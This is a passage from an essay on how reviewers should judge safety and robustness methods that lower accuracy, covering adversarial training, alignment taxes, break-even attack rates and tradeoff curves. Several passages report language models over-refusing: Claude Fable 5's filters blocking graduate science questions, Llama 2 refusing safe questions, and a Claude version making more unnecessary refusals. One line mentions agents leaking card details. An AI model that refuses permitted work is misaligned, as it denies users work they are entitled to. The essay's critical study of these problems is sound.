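Reviewers sometimes notice warning signs before publication. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) proposed altering training images jointly, accounting for how the images in a batch relate to one another, and reported much better robust accuracy than earlier methods. In the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 1 liked the idea but wrote that "the adversarial evaluation seems suspect".

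All three reviewers raised suspicions because an attacker without access to the network seemed to do slightly better than one with full access. The network kept 59.7% accuracy against the attacker without access and 60.6% against the strongest attack with full access. Knowing more about the network should help an attacker, so the full-access attacks might have been failing for technical reasons, in which case the network was less robust than it looked.

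The authors replied that they had mistakenly reported results from a full-access attack as no-access results. They also ran stronger attacks and promised to release their code. Reviewer 1 raised the score from 5 to 7 but remained concerned that the authors hadn't noticed the error themselves. Reviewer 2, who had leaned towards rejection, now recommended acceptance but still considered one of the new attacks weak.

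Reviewer 3 also suspected that the authors had run an attack five times on the whole test set and reported the run with the lowest accuracy. They should have counted an image as correct only if the network labelled it correctly in all five runs. Suppose one run fools the network on only the first of two images, and another run fools it on only the second. Each run gives 50% accuracy, but the attacker can fool the network on both images, so robust accuracy is zero. NeurIPS accepted the paper.

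None of the three reviewers complained about clean accuracy, and penalising its loss would be a poor way to catch weak defences, because a defence that does almost nothing may lose very little of it. For instance, the ICLR defence with almost no robust accuracy on RobustBench has only about one point less clean accuracy than the ordinary network there. Stronger attacks and public code are better remedies. Tramèr and colleagues caution that the ideas behind the defences they broke may still have merit.

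Still, better testing doesn't remove all doubt. The same researchers concluded that a good attack has to be adapted to each defence and cannot be automated, so a reviewer with a few weeks and no access to the code will rarely know whether a gain is real. It seems reasonable for that reviewer to accept a small loss of clean accuracy more readily than a large one.

Language models can also become more restrictive without becoming safer. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than earlier versions at detecting risky biology requests, but its J score was 65% lower. On this test, the newer version therefore made more unnecessary refusals and provided no extra protection.

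### Costly methods may go unused

A defence can't protect people who decide not to use it because it lowers accuracy. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) warned that many people may give up robustness in a classifier if they can get better accuracy on ordinary inputs without it.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a similar argument about language models around the end of 2022. His essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the cost of developing a safer model and the delay before its release. A benchmark score measures only the lost performance. Leike suggests expressing it as the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to attempt each task twice and keep the better answer to match a competing model, it needs twice as much computing to run, which is a tax of 100%.

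Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He acknowledged that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

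Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened requests about biology and cybersecurity, among other subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the filters affected independent tests. In tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when a weaker Claude model answered the questions that the filters had blocked. Counting the blocked questions as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

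Some customers apparently did look elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. One founder's account is weak evidence, though. Fable 5.1, released in September, had roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, but Anthropic had already said in June that it was starting cautiously and meant to improve. The November version still has strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

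The main weakness of the adoption argument is that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what customers want. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broader range of work, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An accountant might never see the filters that a biologist would notice constantly.

Leike gives a clearer example in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, which at first lost points on some standard question-answering and translation benchmarks. People still preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. A reviewer who rejected the method because of its benchmark scores would have rejected something most of OpenAI's customers wanted.

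Competition also matters less for some uses. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research, where the aim is to make progress rather than win customers. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the cost of developing that model. Even for commercial products, his argument assumes that nobody enforces safety standards on all companies. If every competitor faces the same tax, it no longer puts any one company at a disadvantage.

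### Pressure to find better methods

If reviewers readily accept methods that trade accuracy for safety, researchers have less reason to look for methods that avoid the trade. Serdar and Mertayak set a stricter standard for their planned training experiments. They will count a method as an improvement only if the model holds back fewer authorised actions, or answers more consistently, without allowing more unsafe actions. A conference could similarly require a new defence to raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

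Complaints about a safety method's side effects sometimes lead to improvements. After Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their results, and others made similar criticisms, the developers of Llama 2 removed its system prompt. The share of safe questions that the model fully refused fell from 38% to 14%.

Anthropic also made the biology filter on Fable 5 more precise by rewriting the rules it learns from, consulting experts and retraining it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figures. In both cases the pressure came from users or outside researchers, so this is only indirect evidence that strict conference reviewing would work.

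The best reply to this argument is that an early method may need to be released before anyone can reduce its drawbacks. The Fable 5 case also supports this reply. Anthropic knowingly launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

In robustness research, too, later work reduced the loss of clean accuracy, often by building on the training method of Mądry and colleagues. A strict rule against lost accuracy would have kept their original paper out of ICLR. The paper would still have been available online, so rejection might have slowed later work without preventing it.

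A rule that defences must not lower accuracy would also tempt authors to hide any loss. They could test their defence with a weak attack, or tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

Reviewers can keep most of the pressure to preserve accuracy with a milder rule that compares a new defence's accuracy with that of existing defences of similar robustness. The defence by Mądry and colleagues would have passed, because they knew of no equally robust defence. A new method that was no more robust than an existing one and lost ten more points of clean accuracy would need some other advantage to justify publication.

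## The case for accepting lower accuracy as a price

Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, but adversarial training is meant to handle hostile ones. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues makes 790 more mistakes than the ordinary network on 10,000 unaltered photographs, but about 4,230 fewer on 10,000 attacked ones. Someone sorting holiday pictures has no attackers, so they would get the extra mistakes and no benefit. A website that uses a classifier to block banned images does have attackers. They will look for an alteration that gets past the classifier and keep using it, so their images won't be a random sample.

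People who accept lower accuracy in exchange for safety judge a model by how well it does the job the safety method is for. The area chair of the few-shot paper came close to this view by asking the authors to discuss the lost accuracy without expecting them to eliminate it. The same reasoning applies to a language model that loses points by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models would have them fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

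Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, give an analogy that supporters of this view could use. A person who becomes more resistant to poison doesn't become noticeably more intelligent, so an intelligence test would be a strange way to judge an antidote. They also give an opposing argument that robustness is part of being capable, since self-driving cars aren't widely used because they aren't robust enough. They don't trust either argument without measurements.

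Rare failures can also matter more than an average suggests. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss AI risks that could permanently limit humanity's future. They measure reliability in "nines":

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $k$ is the number of nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. For most purposes some level of reliability is good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is when failure would mean a disaster from which nobody can recover. If a method added a nine of protection against such a disaster, a few points of benchmark accuracy would be a small loss in comparison.

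Today's robust image classifiers provide far less protection than that. Suppose an attacker needs only one success and can try several randomly chosen photographs. Against a network with 45.8% robust accuracy, three photographs give the attacker a better than 90% chance of success. Against the top model on RobustBench, with 73.71%, the attacker needs eight. The argument from rare disasters therefore supports publishing robustness research more than it supports relying on current models. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue for doing such research early, because safety features cost more to add late in a system's development and sometimes can't be added at all.

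### Accuracy from patterns people cannot see

A robust classifier may lose accuracy partly because it stops using patterns that an attacker could exploit. The best-known evidence for such patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on photographs with apparently wrong labels.

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a cat, and chose a new class for it, such as "dog".
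2. They altered the photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "dog". To a person it still looked like a cat.
3. They added the altered photograph to a new training set with the label "dog".

After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They chose each photograph's new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, under which every cat, for instance, became a "dog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a much larger photograph collection.

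| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps classify normal photographs, because what a person could see in the training set was useless or misleading.

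The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than random labels but stronger evidence. With random labels, the alterations might have added faint visible traces of the new class, and a follow-up analysis found that a network could gain a little accuracy from such traces. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what cats look like to people would have labelled real cats as dogs. The trained network still labelled 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

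Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns behind this result non-robust features. In their theory, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the feature averages zero over all images, it is useful when

$$\text{average of } y\cdot f(x) > 0$$

and robustly useful when this remains true after the attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

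$$\text{average of } \min_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta) > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct class, but an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong one. Adversarial training discourages the network from using such features for this reason, whereas ordinary training rewards it for using any useful feature.

A second experiment supports this account. The researchers started with randomly chosen photographs and adjusted each one until an adversarially trained network represented it internally much as it represented a given training image. They gave the adjusted photograph that image's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these photographs was fairly accurate and somewhat robust to attacks, although its training included none. When the researchers made the photographs with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but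 had almost no robustness.

If non-robust features explain the lost accuracy, a reviewer who objects to the loss is partly objecting to the method working as intended. But the experiments don't show how much an ordinary network depends on these features. A network that can get 43.7% accuracy from hidden patterns may hardly need them when it can also use ears and tails. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the results how many of the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost came from giving up non-robust features. In the NeurIPS (2019) reviews, Reviewer 3 praised the experiments but wondered how sensitive the result was to the size of the alterations.

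It also isn't obvious that a model should ignore features that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, stresses that these features help predict the labels of natural images and are not just quirks of one training set. People may miss them because human perception is less acute. A radiologist might want a model that detects real signs of disease that doctors cannot see, as long as nobody is tampering with the scans. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe robust training as imposing a prior, meaning a built-in preference for some features over others. Whether that preference is worth the lost accuracy depends on how people will use the model.

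### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain both the vulnerability and the lost accuracy differently. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by having them share neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This normally does little harm because few features are active at once and the network can suppress weak signals, but an attacker can activate many features together. If 50 unrelated features each add only 0.01 to the apparent strength of "dog", together they add 0.5.

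The researchers tested this idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, many of the robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so superposition does not fully explain robustness.

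The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet measure their superposition exactly or change it at will. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a small number of separate features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, as one would expect if robust networks have less superposition. The experiment cannot show that reducing superposition would make a real classifier more robust. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and might be the main one.

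They can also explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues. In their view, an alteration that makes a network classify a cat as a dog activates a mixture of features that the network normally uses for other purposes. A new network trained on such alterations therefore learns something useful about normal images.

For a reviewer, the two explanations differ mainly in what the model has lost. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of the lost accuracy came from patterns that an attacker can manipulate, and a user who fears attacks may not want it back. If superposition is the main cause, robust training leaves the network with less room for features, including good ones. Losing accuracy would then hurt even that user, although a larger network might recover some of it. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks cope better with adversarial training, which fits the superposition explanation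 but doesn't prove it. Both causes could also operate at once.

### Safety gains that come from greater capability

Some safety researchers worry that a paper may report better safety only because its model is more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained to handle. Image classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tend to be better at this, so a new training method could raise both scores without making the model any safer than its accuracy would predict. A more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

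Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, and to show that it improves the balance between them. Under this standard, higher benchmark accuracy is not evidence of safety and may even be a reason for suspicion. A method that makes a model more robust without making it more accurate is a clearer contribution to safety.

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, later measured how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability. They tested 26 chat models on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. Finally, they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

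The table shows some of the correlations. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour. For image models and for calibration, accuracy on a single benchmark replaced the capability score.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
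| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Attacked ImageNet photographs | Withstands deliberate alterations | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

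Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with general capability at least as strongly as capability tests do with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The result for attacked photographs matters most for robustness papers. Among the 63 adversarially trained models in this comparison, those with higher clean accuracy tended to be less robust, so a reviewer who ranked them by clean accuracy alone would tend to favour the less robust ones. The correlation is moderate, though, and does not show that any particular method has to lose accuracy.

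Correlations between capability and safety scores across models can also mislead. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so both scores may rise even if capability contributes nothing to safety. Comparing one model's scores before and after applying a method avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues acknowledge such comparisons but doubt that researchers will keep to them once a benchmark becomes popular, because building a more capable model is an easy way to get a better score.

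Later studies suggest that the link between safety and capability is even less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

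The choice of metric can change how closely safety scores appear to track capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71. When it counted only how often models recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. The researchers also saw an apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks disappear as they added models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with eighteen, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a tradeoff is unavoidable when they are based on only a handful of models.

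A gain on one safety benchmark also does not imply a gain on others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which many developers report as a measure of bias, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. A reviewer asked to accept lower accuracy in return for "safety" should therefore find out exactly what has improved.

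### How large a loss is too large?

The case for accepting lower accuracy doesn't specify how much a method may lose. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors to measure the effect on capability but set no limit. They do want researchers to reduce the drawbacks of safety features, because future developers will weigh those drawbacks against the benefits when deciding which features to include.

They also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which would be a poor rule if reviewers took it literally. If the ratio is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the network of Mądry and colleagues scores 0.52, while a classifier that always answers "ship" scores a perfect 1 because its robust and clean accuracy are both 10%.

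A sensible limit on lost accuracy depends on who will attack the model, how often, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A break-even attack rate helps with how often, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad. CIFAR-10 results can't settle these questions either, because nobody's safety depends on classifying its images. Authors can therefore assume whichever use makes their method look worthwhile.

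Researchers can also use the argument to excuse a poor method. If an adversarially trained network loses ten points of accuracy because they tuned it badly, they can still say that the lost accuracy came from non-robust features. Reviewers can't refute that claim from the accuracy figure alone. A better-tuned network of the same design, equally robust but more accurate, would show that at least part of the loss was unnecessary.

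An accuracy loss is especially tempting to excuse when damage to a model automatically improves its safety score. Models score well on the WMDP benchmark by failing to answer questions about dangerous subjects, so a method that made a model forget everything would appear to work very well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem by noting that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful weapon designs that GPT-2 could not. Researchers who claim to have removed dangerous knowledge therefore need to show that the model still knows ordinary biology.

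Authors could make the argument harder to abuse by stating the intended use and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before they run their experiments. Kira and colleagues set a five-point limit for place recognition in advance, which kept them from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results. But the limit was still their own choice, and someone with a less accurate initial model or more determined attackers might have chosen two points or fifteen.

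## The case for reporting the whole tradeoff curve

Authors can report the accuracy and safety scores of several versions of a model and let users choose how much accuracy to give up for safety. For image classifiers, a short calculation shows how much the best version depends on how often attackers strike.

### The break-even attack rate

Suppose attackers have altered a share $p$ of the images that a classifier receives. If its clean accuracy is $C$ and its robust accuracy is $R$, the share of all images it should label correctly is

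$$(1-p)\,C + p\,R$$

Now compare two classifiers, one of which is more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Write $\Delta C$ for the clean accuracy it loses and $\Delta R$ for the robust accuracy it gains. It makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$p\,\Delta R > (1-p)\,\Delta C$$

The two sides are equal at the break-even attack rate:

$$p^{*} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta R}$$

Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained about 45.8 points of robust accuracy, so its break-even rate is 7.9 / 53.7, or about 15%. The few-shot classifier that lost 15 points has a break-even rate of about 32%.

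Some gains in robustness are worth much less. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes a training method called RPAT and compares it with ReBAT, one of the best earlier methods. It also tests a variant of ReBAT that uses stronger attacks late in training. The networks had these scores at the end of training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
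|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.05% | 50.70% |
| ReBAT with stronger training attacks | 78.82% | 51.09% |

The variant loses 3.23 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.39 points of robust accuracy, so it makes fewer mistakes only if attackers have altered more than about 89% of the images (the break-even rate, 3.23 / 3.62). Someone who looked only at robust accuracy would call it an improvement. Wang and Liu advise against using the stronger attacks by default.

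The 89% break-even rate is itself uncertain, because the gain of 0.39 points is only 39 of the 10,000 test images, and Wang and Liu give no margin of error for their averages of three training runs. If the true gain were a full point, the break-even rate would be 76%, and if it were zero, there would be no reason to use the variant.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked image does $k$ times as much harm as any other mistake, the break-even rate becomes

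$$\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + k\,\Delta R}$$

With $k=10$, the variant's rate falls from 89% to 45%, and with $k=100$ it falls to 8%. The variant could therefore suit someone who rarely faces attacks but would suffer badly from a successful one. Authors and reviewers can't know $p$ and $k$ for every user, which is a good reason to publish both accuracies and let users do the calculation.

### What composite scores assume

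A composite score combines several scores into one, and so makes this choice on the user's behalf. The plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which a reviewer of the few-shot paper recommended, is the expected accuracy when $p$ is one half. Wang and Liu report this average and also the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

which lies closer to the lower of the two accuracies. It is zero for a network with no robust accuracy, however well that network does on unaltered images.

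The two composites can rank models differently. In the comparison below, KD+SWA is an earlier method that smooths the network's predictions and averages its parameters over the course of training. RPAT++ combines RPAT and ReBAT.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | 63.07 |

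The break-even rate between KD+SWA and RPAT++ is about 55%, meaning the two models are equally accurate overall when attackers alter that share of the images. The plain average is equivalent to a rate of 50%, so KD+SWA scores slightly higher on it. RPAT++ scores higher on the harmonic mean, which gives robust accuracy more weight. If $C$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy, a small gain in $R$ raises the harmonic mean $(C/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in $C$. Near RPAT++'s scores that ratio is about 2.6, the same relative weight robust accuracy would have if attackers altered 72% of the images.

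This implied attack rate depends on the models' scores, not on how often real attackers alter images. In the same paper, ordinary adversarial training reached 46.32% clean and 17.07% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark. The harmonic mean there weights the two accuracies as if attackers had altered 88% of the images, although there is no obvious reason to expect more attacks on a harder set of images.

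Wang and Liu's table covers eleven methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. Readers can use the expected-accuracy formula to find the best method at each attack rate. MMA, with 85.50% clean and 37.20% robust accuracy, is best when the attack rate is below about 10%, although it ranks ninth by the plain average. KD+SWA is best from about 10% to 55%, and RPAT++ is best above 55%.

However, MMA comes first at low attack rates only because the table contains no ordinary network. The ordinary network on RobustBench, with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, beats all eleven methods until attackers alter about 18% of the images, when KD+SWA overtakes it. The 18% is approximate because the ordinary network has a different design from those in the table. Even so, a curve that leaves out the ordinary network can mislead users who face few attacks.

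*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses a composite score for language models, which multiplies safety by helpfulness. Other models rate each answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1 and judge whether it is safe. A safe answer scores $+h$ and an unsafe one $-h$, and the composite is the average over all answers. A flat refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores close to zero.

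Si and colleagues tested their model in two modes on several sets of mostly harmful requests. In one mode the model refused requests it recognised as seriously dangerous, and in the other it steered the user towards a safe alternative. Steering improved the composite score from 0.140 to 0.201 (44%), but it also raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 4.1%.

The composite score rose because it gives the harm of an unsafe answer the same weight as the benefit of an equally helpful safe one. The published averages show that the refusing mode would score higher if an unsafe answer counted more than about five times as much as a safe one. A weight of five may be too high for mild insults, but it is surely too low for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

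Users can avoid weighting the two scores by setting a minimum for one and maximising the other. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models in a similar way, improving one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Users need to see the separate accuracies to choose a method this way. From Wang and Liu's table, for example, a user who requires 50% robust accuracy would choose RPAT++, while one who accepts 49% would choose KD+SWA.

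### Why one ranking cannot suit everyone

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes the general argument using utility functions from economics, which describe how much someone benefits from a product with given qualities. People who use language models benefit from accuracy, but also from speed, small size, fairness and robustness, and different users weigh these differently. A typical leaderboard rewards only a model's rank on accuracy.

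Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a very simple model scores 78%, a somewhat better one 81% and a large state-of-the-art model 92%. Many people might want a small, fast model that scores 85%, but researchers have little incentive to build it because it would not top the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that leaderboards should also require authors to report other qualities, such as size and speed. Users could then filter out unsuitable models and rank the rest using their own weights.

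The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure what users want, but its argument needs only the mild assumption that everyone prefers more of each good quality if nothing else changes. Under that assumption, dominated models are worse for everyone, but any single ranking of the rest must favour some users over others.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also mention that researchers may value accuracy more than other users do because a reviewer might reject a model that is not state of the art. If so, reviewing helps keep researchers from building useful models.

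Research on AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, has already moved towards tradeoff curves. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) called for evaluations that control for cost, and plotted agents' accuracy against the cost of running them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did the same for nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the tradeoff curve for only one of them. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

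*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent curve, based on 39 models playing ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. Only six models are on the curve of playing strength against cost. The strongest, Gemini 4 Carbon, costs 27.74 cents a turn. Gemini 4 Argon costs 7.24 cents, and its rating implies that it would beat Carbon about 41% of the time. GPT-6 Luna is the weakest of all 39 models, but it is on the curve because it is also the cheapest, at 0.13 cents a turn. A ranking by strength alone would put Luna last and leave out the low cost that might lead someone to choose it.

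A curve of clean against robust accuracy is harder to use than a curve of strength against price, because most users know how much money they can spend, but few know how often attackers will target them or how much harm an attack would do. A break-even rate helps, since someone who cannot say whether attackers will alter 5% or 10% of their images may still be sure that the share will not reach 89%.

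### Choosing the balance after training

*Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, the NeurIPS paper whose network lets users adjust the balance after training, starts from a training loss with two parts,

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on unaltered images, $L_{\text{attacked}}$ is the loss on attacked ones, and $\lambda$ is the adjustable input between 0 and 1.

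Training repeats three steps.

1. For each training image, the program picks $\lambda$ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. It converts $\lambda$ into a long list of numbers and feeds this to small additional networks. They calculate how much to stretch and shift the signals inside the main network.
3. It attacks the image and adjusts the networks to reduce the loss above, with the same value of $\lambda$.

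The first version did not work well. On SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, its robust accuracy stayed around 62% and its clean accuracy below 94% at every setting of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. The researchers traced the problem to batch normalization, a standard step that rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread. These statistics at $\lambda=0$, when the network saw only unaltered images, were very different from those at other values. Using one set of statistics for $\lambda=0$ and another for all other values largely solved the problem.

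With this change, a single network could move from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. The break-even rate between these two settings is about 10%. At values of $\lambda$ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.5, the network did about as well as networks trained separately for those values. Its curve stayed close to theirs when the researchers increased the attack from seven steps to twenty.

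The expected-accuracy formula is one way to answer the NeurIPS reviewer who asked how users should choose a setting. Users can measure both accuracies at several settings and pick the setting with the highest expected accuracy for the likely attack rate. This is safer than setting $\lambda$ to the attack rate itself, such as 0.2 when they expect attackers to alter 20% of images. The training loss has the same form as the formula, with $\lambda$ in place of $p$, but a lower loss does not always mean fewer mistakes.

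### Practical objections

A tradeoff curve can't settle whether reviewers should recommend acceptance, but it helps them judge whether a method would be the right choice for some realistic use. That is the judgment they need to make, since a conference can publish a method without declaring it the best. Only an unusual use would justify ReBAT with stronger training attacks, but a more ordinary one could justify the network of Mądry and colleagues. Reviewers may still disagree about which uses are realistic, but they can argue about attack rates and harms instead of whether a loss of eight points sounds large. If two methods' curves cross, reviewers also need a fair way to compare them, such as checking for dominated models and using a mixing baseline.

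A curve also takes more computing. Each attack step takes roughly as much computing as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much as ordinary training, and training five such networks would take about forty times as much. Many university groups could not afford this for large models, so a strict requirement would favour richer laboratories. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* needs only one training run, but researchers would first have to adapt it to each new defence. Testing three well-chosen settings on a smaller network would often be a reasonable compromise.

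Testing alone can be expensive for agents. Plomecka and colleagues spent about $1.4 million on their games, even after saving some $2.4 million by playing fewer matches between models whose ranking was already clear. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing new agents only on tasks of medium difficulty, which largely preserves their ranking. But scores are harder to predict than rankings from these tasks alone, and a tradeoff curve depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their ranking.

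Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, found a related problem on a software repair benchmark. Testing only tasks of medium difficulty made agents look about 20% cheaper than they were, because the hardest tasks cost the most. They also found that many curves are less precise than they look. On seven benchmarks, they compared each agent on the accuracy-cost curve with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 cases, they could not establish from the data that the more expensive agent was more accurate. In one comparison, an agent that cost $170.78 to run on 48 tasks scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, but the gap could have been due to chance. Curves should therefore include margins of error.

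Authors can also choose axes that make their method look better. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the curve for three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost by the amount of text the model processed, but only one when they measured it in dollars. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that reporting only some measures of cost can misrepresent how efficient a model is, and that no single measure suits every user. Published costs may also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies found one that was 11.7 times their own estimate, apparently because someone had counted reused text twice.

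The score plotted on an axis can also hide differences that matter for safety. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Plotting that score against cost would not show which agent is dangerous.

In robustness research, authors can choose an attack that their defence handles well, or plot only the settings where it outperforms other defences. They can also be selective with a single headline number, and a curve at least gives reviewers more to check. Conferences could limit selective reporting by agreeing on the axes in advance. For image classifiers, they could ask for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy under AutoAttack at two attack strengths, with an undefended network of the same design at one end of the curve.

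## Must robust image classifiers lose accuracy?

If no classifier can be both robust and fully accurate, a reviewer who insists that a defence keep all its clean accuracy is asking for the impossible. If one can, the lost accuracy is a shortcoming of current methods, and reviewers can reasonably expect later papers to reduce it. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support both sides, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data, the model and the number of training images.

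### A task where the loss is unavoidable

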